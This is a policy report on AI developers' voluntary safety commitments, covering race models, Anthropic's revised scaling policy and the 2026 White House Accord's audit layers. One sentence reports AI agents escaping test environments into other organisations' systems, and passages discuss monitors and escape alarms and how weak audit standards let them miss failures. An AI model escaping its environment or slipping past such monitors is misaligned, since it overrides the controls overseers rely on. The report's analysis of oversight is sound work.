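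A charter also cannot impose a penalty larger than what membership is worth to the firm, because a signatory can leave. When AGL and Origin left the Energy Charter, its panel could only criticise them. A nuclear utility that left INPO would risk its insurance, which is why INPO can demand much more. In the invented race, a sanction of 110 would work only if membership was worth at least 110 to the firm.

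### Why shared reputation is a weak incentive

The model includes only the firm's own share of the industry's lost reputation. Suppose the industry has three equal firms and loses 120 in a scandal. The firm that caused the scandal loses 40 and does not count the 80 its two rivals lose. With twelve equal firms, its share would be 10. Even without a race, it would then keep its promise only if a breach was certain to be discovered.

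Lenox compares an industry's reputation to a fishery or shared pasture, which everyone is tempted to let others maintain. He thinks Responsible Care would probably have collapsed without large companies such as Dow and DuPont, which had the most to lose, while outsiders would hardly have noticed a small company's absence.

He also describes how helping outsiders tell firms apart can strengthen the incentive. If customers and regulators could identify the culprit in the three-firm example and blame it alone, it would bear the whole 120. A 0.25 chance of discovery would then be enough, even in the race. Public data can help, and Lenox gives the American register of toxic emissions as an example. Charter membership can help too, but only if the charter keeps bad performers out.

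Lenox and Nash compared four trade association programmes across more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. More polluting firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members that did not comply. Lenox suggests that this explains the difference, but four programmes are too few to rule out other explanations.

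### What one chemical company's accident cost the rest

Stock prices give a rough measure of how much reputation firms share. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* reviews research which found that when one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1% on average. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that made them.

Barnett and King studied how the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations responded to 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. They also left out accidents that injured nobody, because these did not move even the responsible firm's share price. For each firm, they measured how far its share price departed from its expected value in the five days after an accident.

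An average accident, which injured three or four employees, cost the responsible firm about 1.4% of its market value. A death cost it a further 2.6%. The loss to other firms in the same line of business changed over time:

| Period | Average fall in other firms' share prices after an accident |
|---|---|
| Before Bhopal (1980–1984) | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and Responsible Care (1985–1989) | About 1.1% |
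| After Responsible Care began (1990–2000) | Negligible |

This pattern alone does not show that Responsible Care protected the industry, since investors might have forgotten Bhopal. Barnett and King tested for that and found that the time since the disaster did not explain the change. Their better evidence is that, before the programme, an accident at a member of the chemical association lowered other firms' share prices by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. Under the programme, this difference disappeared.

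Joining the programme protected other companies from a firm's accidents but did not protect the firm from theirs. Free-riding non-members therefore received the same protection as the members that paid for the programme.

Barnett and King think communication was the reason. Members gave thousands of plant tours and improved the industry's emergency information service, so the public may have learned less that was new or alarming from an accident. But Barnett and King did not measure this communication directly, and their models account for only 1 to 2% of the variation in share prices.

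The finding casts doubt on the idea that reputation will enforce a charter. King and Lenox had found that members reduced their emissions no faster than other firms, so the programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation without making its members cleaner. If outsiders become more forgiving of the culprit as well as its rivals, *h* shrinks, and the culprit has less reason to keep its promise. Some later evidence favours the programme. According to Tuck School of Business, King and two colleagues found that participants had become more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste.

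Investors seem to care whether an accident was the company's fault. In *The Impact of Industrial Incidents on Stock Market Volatility*, safety violations caused larger falls in share prices than other kinds of incident. Each injury cost a listed company about $14 million in market value, and each death between $465 million and $720 million. For listed companies, a fall in share price is therefore part of the sanction. But this sanction comes only after something has gone wrong and become public, and a firm that skips a safety test may go years without an accident.

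### Pledges in a model of an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses evolutionary game theory to study pledges between AI developers. In this kind of model, players tend to copy whoever is doing better rather than work out the best strategy in advance, and the researchers calculate which strategies become common.

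Two developers compete in a race of about 100 rounds. Working safely costs 1 per round, while working unsafely costs nothing and is 1.5 times as fast. The first to finish wins a prize of 10,000, far more than either earns along the way, and they share it if they tie. An unsafe developer may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained.

What is best for the developers depends on the chance of disaster, *d*. Two unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so their return per round is about 1.5(1 − *d*) times as high. With these numbers, three ranges follow:

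- Below about 33%, both developers do better by taking the risk.
- Between about 33% and 78%, both would do better by working safely. But a safe developer loses the whole prize to an unsafe rival, so unsafe work spreads.
- Above about 78%, disasters are so likely that safe work spreads without any pledge.

Han and colleagues then let the developers make a pledge before the race, and the pledge takes effect only if both agree. Developers that refuse may work safely or unsafely. Others agree but break the pledge. Of those that keep it, some punish a developer that breaks it, which slows both developers down. In a second version, an outside institution punishes the developer that breaks the pledge, without slowing the other one.

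With pledges and effective punishment, the outcome was close to the best for developers in all three ranges of risk. Where the risk was low, most developers refused to sign and took it. The option to refuse mattered because punishing all unsafe work also discouraged risks worth taking. In the middle range, unsafe work was less common than when developers could punish each other but not make pledges, especially if punishing others slowed the punisher a lot. When punishment slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers signed and then cheated.

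In part of the middle range, refusing to sign had no benefit because the punishing signatories worked safely only with other signatories. They worked unsafely against everyone else, so a developer that refused gained no lead over them. A real company that promised safety only when its rivals did the same would remove much of the rivals' advantage from refusing, but it would add to the danger by working unsafely when they refused.

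The model's assumptions favor pledges in several ways. A developer can always see whether its partner cheated in an earlier round, so cheating never stays secret. The punishment directly removes the cheat's lead and, at its strongest, leaves the cheat half as fast as an honest developer. Han and colleagues suggest that legal contracts could make pledges binding, but few voluntary charters give signatories the power to slow one another down, and competition law limits what rivals can arrange among themselves. A disaster in the model also hurts only the developer that took the risk, so the low-risk range is best for the two developers but not necessarily for people affected by their products.

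### When every developer shares the danger

More recent models drop that last assumption and allow a catastrophe caused by one developer to destroy every developer's business. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies racing from a system that can automate machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Slower progress allows more safety research before each new level of capability, but the company may lose a commercial prize to a faster rival.

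Gan asks how much a month's delay must reduce danger before a company will accept it. He measures danger as the total hazard built up over the race, which is roughly the chance of catastrophe when that chance is small. If a common rule slows everyone equally, the delay must lower the hazard by 0.25 percentage points to make up for receiving profits later. A company acting alone bears only a third of the hazard it creates, so it needs a reduction three times as large, or 0.75 points. The risk of losing the prize adds another 7.5 points, bringing the total to about 8.3, or 33 times the reduction needed under a common rule.

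The prize corresponds to the lead, *r*, in the simple model, and the two-thirds of the hazard that a company ignores is like the reputational damage that falls on its rivals. Gan concludes that companies would not keep a voluntary pledge to go at the slower pace, because each would gain by speeding up again. If only one company slowed down, its rivals would slow only part of the way.

Checks on safety work do not remove this incentive. In one calculation by Gan, requiring every company to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, but the companies respond by racing faster. Adding a common rule on speed lowers the chance to about 4%.

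The numbers are illustrative. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that companies would spend half their computing power on the race. He acknowledges that the large role of the prize partly results from these assumptions. His common rule would also cut capability research to 0.06% of computing power, which is practically a halt and a much deeper cut than most pledges would require.

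In Gan's model, secrecy hides broken promises and also protects the lead that makes breaking them worthwhile. If every company published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and the incentive to race would disappear. Gan notes that in practice companies publish late and keep some work private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### When rivals can retaliate

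In the simple model, the firm decides once, but real competitors deal with each other for years, and a firm may keep a promise because its rivals would stop keeping theirs if it cheated. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this with two AI companies that can change how fast they advance at any moment. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety knowledge, both companies face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

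In the simplest version, this risk is a constant, *λ*. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*, and safety advances at a fraction *g* of the companies' top speed. The outcome depends on two thresholds:

- If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies cannot sustain a safe pace. Racing together is more profitable for both, even with the risk.
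- If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, always racing is no longer stable, because a company would gain by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does.
- Between the two, the companies may end up either racing or keeping to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

A pledge could be most useful between the thresholds, where both companies prefer the safe pace but neither can bring it about alone. It could help each company expect restraint from the other. The threat of a permanent race would then deter a breach without any panel or fine.

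The threat works less well if a breach stays hidden. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that see each other's models only when they are released, some time after development. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a company that cheats can build before its rival reacts. Between the thresholds, companies can sustain the safe pace only if the delay is short enough. A panel could shorten the delay by examining unreleased models, but not by reading published reports.

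The threat of retaliation also deters less near the end of a race, when a company that expects to win outright has little to fear from its rivals later. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar problem in another model of an AI race, where verifying research slowed the race during development but made its final stage less stable.

### Staff, customers and very large harms

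The simple model also treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but employees who care about safety may refuse to take part in a breach, resign or tell a regulator, as the engineers at Peach Bottom did. They make discovery more likely even when a panel sees nothing, and replacing them costs money. But employees who own shares in the company also profit from its lead.

Customers can change the calculation more directly by asking for proof. Suppose a contract worth 20 in the invented race goes only to a firm that can show it did the test. A firm that skipped the test loses the contract even if nobody discovers the breach. That loss cancels the advantage of the lead, so a 0.25 chance of discovery is again enough to deter a breach.

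For competition to reward firms that keep their promises, customers need evidence that poor performers cannot easily obtain. Barnett and King list four conditions: joining must be too burdensome to be worthwhile for poor performers, good performers must want to join, someone credible must certify compliance, and outsiders must be able to reward or punish individual firms. They cite supporting evidence from international management standards aimed at buyers and suppliers. Responsible Care had no outside certification in its first decade. In *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King argues that self-governance will fulfil its potential only if outsiders reward the programmes that work and punish those that do not.

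Some harms are too large for any of these penalties, because a firm cannot lose more than it is worth. If the firm in the invented race is worth 100 and has a 0.2 chance of being discovered, its expected loss is at most 20, less than the 30 it gains by breaking its promise. No sanction on the company could deter it unless the chance of discovery rose to at least 0.3.

The prospect of a shared catastrophe may not deter it either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes a "cancellation effect", which *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) explains. The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same for the leader and the follower in the race, so it cancels out when a company compares the two positions. Fudenberg and Koh reach a more hopeful result, probably because in their model a company that slows down can persuade its rival to slow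 down too. But these companies count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that a safe pace would be easier to sustain if companies also counted society's losses.

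## Voluntary safety commitments by AI developers, 2023 to early 2026

In July 2023 seven AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the White House about the safety of their most powerful models. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. In May 2024 sixteen companies, nine of which had also signed the White House commitments, made another set at a summit in Seoul. No one was responsible for checking whether the companies kept either set of commitments.

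### What the companies promised

The White House promises took up three pages. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, summarise them. The companies would:

- test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, using both their own staff and outside experts (an exercise called red-teaming);
- share information about risks with each other and with governments;
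- protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- mark AI-made audio and images so that people can recognise them;
- report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and how people should use them;
- research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help the public understand it.

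The July text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so it did not apply to GPT-4 or its rivals. A company behind the leaders could have released several new models that the text did not cover. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each signatory's own best model.

The Seoul commitments drew signatories from further abroad, including Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu (now Z.ai) from China. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), companies pledged to develop safety frameworks, which set out how a developer evaluates and manages severe risks. Two years after the pledge, the institute was still telling Mistral and Z.ai to publish a full framework.

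Neither the White House commitments nor the Seoul commitments included a common measure, a panel or a sanction. The White House text did not specify how much red-teaming was enough, and the Seoul text left each company to write its own framework. A company that did nothing would have broken its promise, but no outside body had the authority to rule that it had done so or to penalise it.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses a definition of accountability with three conditions. Outsiders must be able to observe what an organisation does, a competent body must be able to make it justify itself, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Rost finds all three in American regulation of medical devices, where manufacturers submit evidence before a sale and the regulator can order recalls. The AI companies had promised some public reporting, which covers only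 part of the first condition.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The developers had an association that could have done some of the checking. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The founders said in a joint announcement (Google's *Frontier Model Forum*) that the Forum would support safety research, identify good practice and help companies and governments share information about risks securely. The Forum has since published technical reports on how to implement safety frameworks.

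Members of the Frontier Model Forum had to develop and deploy frontier models and demonstrate a strong commitment to safety. A strict entry test could keep out the poor performers that a loose scheme attracts. But the founders did not explain who would judge a member's commitment or what would happen if it weakened. They planned an advisory board to guide the Forum's priorities, but their announcement included no scores, audits or penalties for members. Even the American chemical association required every member to submit a signed self-assessment in the early years of Responsible Care.

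### What the companies could show for their promises

Wang and colleagues made the first comprehensive check of the White House promises. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For example, one indicator was whether a company gave access to model weights only to staff who needed it. They assessed 16 companies on every indicator, making 480 decisions in total.

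The researchers counted only what companies had published by the end of 2024, leaving out press reports, leaks and outside analysis. They searched by hand and used an AI search tool to find more documents. Two of them independently scored every indicator and agreed on 363 of the 480 (about 76%). The whole team discussed the rest. They blame much of the disagreement on vague wording, since it is hard to say what counts as "protecting children" or "advancing privacy".

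The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had also had the least time, having signed less than six months before the cut-off. The averages for each promise varied even more:

| Promise | Average score | What lay behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Companies that made neither still got the points |
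| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams |
| Sharing information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the risks listed |
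| Helping with society's problems | 35% | No company got credit for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The study gives two figures for protecting model weights because Palantir gets full marks in its tables but none in its text. Weight protection is the weakest area under either figure.

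Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises already suited the early signatories' businesses better. They also found that the Forum's six members averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies.

These two gaps largely overlap, because six of the seven early signatories are the Forum's members. The seventh, Inflection, scored only 37%, below the average for the September group. This suggests that signing early made little difference by itself, though Inflection is only one company. Forum membership earned companies a point for sharing information on risks, but one indicator out of 30 explains very little of a 33-point gap. The members include the largest developers of frontier models, which have more staff to test models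 and write reports.

### Silence and inaction

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its promise. The company may have kept it without publishing anything, and only one of the eight promises was to publish.

What a zero means therefore depends on the commitment. A company has good reason not to describe how it guards its model weights, since the description could help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points, so the others could probably reveal something. By contrast, a zero on rewards for reporting flaws probably does mean the company hasn't acted, because a reward that nobody knows about attracts no reports.

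High scores also need to be interpreted with care, because Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for steps in the right direction even when their other actions undermined those steps. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although its use of end-to-end encryption prevents the detection of some abuse.

The study also does not show that the promises changed anything. It does not compare signatories with companies that did not sign, and its search covered actions from the beginning of 2023, about six months before the first signatures. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report, for instance six months after signing, on what they did for each promise and whether they would have done it anyway. Whether a company would have acted anyway would be hard to verify, but the rest of the report would save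 outsiders from searching through hundreds of documents.

### Grades without the companies' consent

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI developers with or without their consent. Its Summer 2026 index, the fourth edition, rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected public documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June 2026, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts chosen by the institute gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. One of them, Robert Trager, co-wrote the comparison of AI with nuclear power and aviation.

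Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for its preparations to control AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

The index does some of the work of an independent panel, but its position differs from that of a panel the signatories have agreed to:

| | Energy Charter's national panel | AI Safety Index |
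|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Companies that signed | Leading developers the institute selects |
| What the experts see | Disclosures, submissions and chief executives in person | Public evidence and voluntary survey answers |
| What they publish | Recommendations, mostly to the group | Grades for each company |
| How a company can avoid it | Leave the charter | Refuse the survey, but not the grade |
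| Who can end it | The signatories | The institute |

The index's independence is an advantage. The American chemical association closed its advisory panel when it no longer wanted one, but AI companies cannot close the institute. The institute can also grade DeepSeek and Alibaba, which signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments.

But the experts have less access than the Energy Charter's panel had. They cannot question chief executives, and the institute admits that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. xAI answered the previous survey but not this one, and its grade fell from D to F.

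A poor grade also does not show that a company broke a promise, because the companies never agreed to the institute's standards. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. A developer could keep every commitment it has made and still do badly on this indicator. The experts weigh the indicators as they see fit, and their individual grades are confidential, so readers cannot tell how much any one indicator mattered. Wang and colleagues used a cruder yes-or-no method but published the reason for every score.

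OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead in both assessments. Both assessments rely heavily on what companies publish and so favour those that publish most, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

The only penalty the institute can impose is bad publicity. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the grades and the experts' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development at specified danger levels. Anthropic, which received the best grade, had rewritten its pledge in February 2026.

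### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of the safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Under the policy, if a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, quote the company's description of its old policy as a public promise not to build or release a model "capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready. The policy also had an escape clause, which at first applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer bringing the world close to catastrophe. From the second version, Anthropic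 could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent measures.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of its more ambitious recommendations for the industry that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

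| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Do not train or deploy | Delay only under certain conditions, which depend on rivals |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required |
| Security against theft by states | A commitment for future models | A recommendation for the industry |
| Reporting on risk | Mainly model by model | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and public safety goals |

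Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with a highly capable model can make such a case, it will wait until its own safeguards match theirs. To count as highly capable, a model must be able to do something like compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

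Anthropic does not promise to delay when several developers are close together and one of them is careless. It thinks this situation is likely enough to prepare for, and this is also when a pause would hurt the company most. Anthropic also judges for itself how far ahead it is and how safe its rivals are.

### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge is competition. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Issuepedia's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, telling *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In the incentive model described earlier, he is saying that the lead a rival would gain is worth more than the promise.

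Anthropic (2026) gives three further reasons in its announcement of the new version. First, it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had passed a threshold. For instance, its models did well on quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials took so long that newer models were out before the trials finished. Second, Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but the American government had turned towards competitiveness instead. Third, one company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone.

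Williams and Freund report that the company also argued that the old rules gave it a reason not to admit a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. The timing lends this some support. According to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy, the company decided on 10 February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate a junior researcher's work, but added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and subjective. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one. Anthropic had published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, so it did not simply ignore the problem, but a company that controls its own thresholds can change one just as it becomes inconvenient.

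### What the critics answered

The experts behind the AI Safety Index called the industry's retreat a "moving goalpost", and the institute that publishes the index asked Anthropic to restore its commitments on pausing. Williams and Freund were also critical at first but came to a more favourable view. They argue that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause by a leading developer would have been a believable warning because it is costly, and it might have pushed governments to act. A developer that reports that the risks are too high while defending its release will not have the same effect.

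They nevertheless accept that competition is a real problem. If Anthropic had kept the pledge and then used its escape clause, it would have had to argue that its model added little risk, even if that was untrue. They prefer an open change of policy to a promise the company would not have kept. But they say that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should by its own logic campaign harder for regulation that binds everyone. It could also have made some commitments that do not depend on rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals.

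Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise it, although it had been easy to see it as "binding ourselves to the mast". This argument helps Anthropic less than it might seem, because if the old pledge was that flexible, the company got credit for a stronger promise than it had made. That is one of the main dangers of any voluntary charter.

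Williams and Freund worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. The index's finding about four companies does not prove that the others copied Anthropic, because all four faced the same competition. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. All three wanted companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time on terms that outsiders could verify. The institute notes that no company offered to stop before the others.

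### Whether the commitments did any good

Anthropic's review of its policy contains the best case for these commitments. The company says the old rules led it to develop better filters to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that it introduced the full set of ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. This is plausible, because managers who want to launch a model will pay for filters if the launch depends on them. However, the evidence comes from the company itself, which might have built the filters anyway to avoid a scandal.

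The same episode shows the limits of a rule a company writes for itself. In the month it activated the safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It also says that the ASL-3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost but that those for higher levels might not. The pledge seems to have worked while it was affordable, but Anthropic rewrote it before it became expensive to keep.

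Soon after Anthropic adopted its framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and by March 2026 eleven other companies had done so, according to Williams and Freund. The frameworks gave outsiders something to read and criticise. But copying a document takes little effort, and when researchers scored the frameworks in 2025, the median score was only 18%.

The frameworks gave developers, researchers and officials a shared vocabulary of capability thresholds and matching safeguards, which made it easier for the institute's experts to compare nine companies. Each company still sets its own thresholds, so there is no shared scale. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but concedes that this mostly did not happen.

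The commitments' influence on law may be more lasting. California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks of this kind, and Williams and Freund describe the voluntary versions as a foundation for those rules. Without the voluntary versions, lawmakers might still have regulated AI, but with fewer working examples to draw on.

Version 3.0 also added a form of outside review. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, receive an almost complete copy of its risk report and can publish their criticism, apart from confidential details. This is better than the early chemical codes, under which the company owned the verifier's report. But Anthropic must use a reviewer only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. When it introduced the rule, none of its models required a review, although it was running trials.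 In a separate yearly review, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

Anthropic has since strengthened the arrangement. From April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could request a review and had to approve the choice of reviewer. Other developers shared no such rule, and outside review was largely left to each company until the White House became involved. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

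## The White House Accord of 2026 and outside assessors inside AI companies

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four measures to control and check their most powerful models, including bringing in an outside auditor or evaluator. Nobody had that role under the commitments of 2023 and 2024. The accord followed a summer in which several signatories' AI agents got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems.

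Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), so the accord's title does not refer to a new kind of model.

Anthropic and OpenAI had separately promised that month to let outside assessors work inside their companies. These assessors are organisations independent of the developer that examine its models, safeguards or procedures. The accord describes the outsider's role in only one sentence, so these arrangements are the best guide to what an outsider may see.

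### The four layers

The accord is two pages long, and one of them is for signatures, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four "layers of controls and audits":

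1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It pays particular attention to cybersecurity and to biological and chemical threats, and makes sure that its models do not hack into systems.
2. *An internal checking team.* This team confirms that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. *An outside auditor or evaluator.* An independent organisation assesses whether the controls work.
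4. *A board committee.* An independent committee of directors receives reports from everyone above and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

Suppose a company has an alarm meant to go off when an AI agent tries to leave its test environment. In the first layer, engineers run the alarm. The checking team stages a fake escape to test it, and the outside auditor repeats the test or reviews the team's records. If the alarm fails one time in five, the directors hear about it and make managers fix it. Large companies check their accounts in much the same way, with internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board.

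The signatories also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law over time, but said they were committed to them in any case.

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. He also told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. None of the four layers has companies police each other. Each company picks its own auditor, who reports to that company's directors, and no signatory sees another's results. Nuclear utilities come much closer to policing each other through INPO.

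Several large technology companies did not sign the accord, including Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder did attend the White House meeting.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a significant positive step. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) also found the accord positive in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

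### What the text leaves open

The accord does not define who may serve as an outside assessor. Business Standard notes that it neither creates a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. An "auditor or evaluator" could be an accounting firm, a cybersecurity company or a research laboratory with a dozen staff. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, because two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. In her example, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report on controls it helped design.

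Desai's article discloses that she runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, independent reviews of their work and, where appropriate, accreditation. Such rules would bring business to firms like hers and could shut out small research groups that understand the models better. She concedes that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. Her commercial interest is a reason to be careful with her remedies, but the gap she describes is plain from the text.

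The standard for the audit is just as loose. The outsider assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company intends a monitor to check one in every thousand of its agents' actions, and the monitor does so, it meets the standard however much it misses. The chemical industry's verifiers sometimes checked emergency plans in the same way.

None of the four layers requires anyone to publish anything. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, so a company could receive a damning one without customers, rivals or the government hearing about it.

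The directors must ensure that the company fixes any problems the auditor finds, but they have no deadline. The company does not have to stop training the model, delay its release or warn anyone in the meantime. A signatory that ignored a bad finding would break its promise, but the only sanction would be embarrassment if people found out.

### The dates agreed in December

A White House task force on AI took charge of following up the accord. It adopted its own charter, or terms of reference, in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December members of the task force met the signatories' representatives and agreed on dates, which Reuters reported from a White House statement. (The statement lists SpaceX where the accord had xAI. Elon Musk runs both.)

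| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire the outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have a board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

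Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding agreement. It does add some, because the September text had no dates by which to judge a company late. In January a journalist can ask each company which auditor it hired, and a company that refuses to answer will look bad.

But the commitments are modest. By the end of December, a company only has to announce a process for introducing controls. The controls don't have to be working by then. The promise about the board committee is only an aim. It is also unclear whether "minimum internal standards" means one set that all six companies share or a separate set that each company writes for itself. Only a shared set would let outsiders compare the companies.

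The order of the dates is also odd, because the companies are to hire auditors a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to check. An auditor hired that early could help make the standards stricter, but it would then be auditing controls it had helped design, which is the conflict of interest in Desai's example.

Anthropic and OpenAI may have to do little to meet the first deadline. Anthropic announced an outside evaluator before it signed the accord, and OpenAI had agreements with four assessors more than two weeks before the December meeting. Because the accord does not define an auditor, both can argue that they have already kept this promise.

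### The promise of employee-like access

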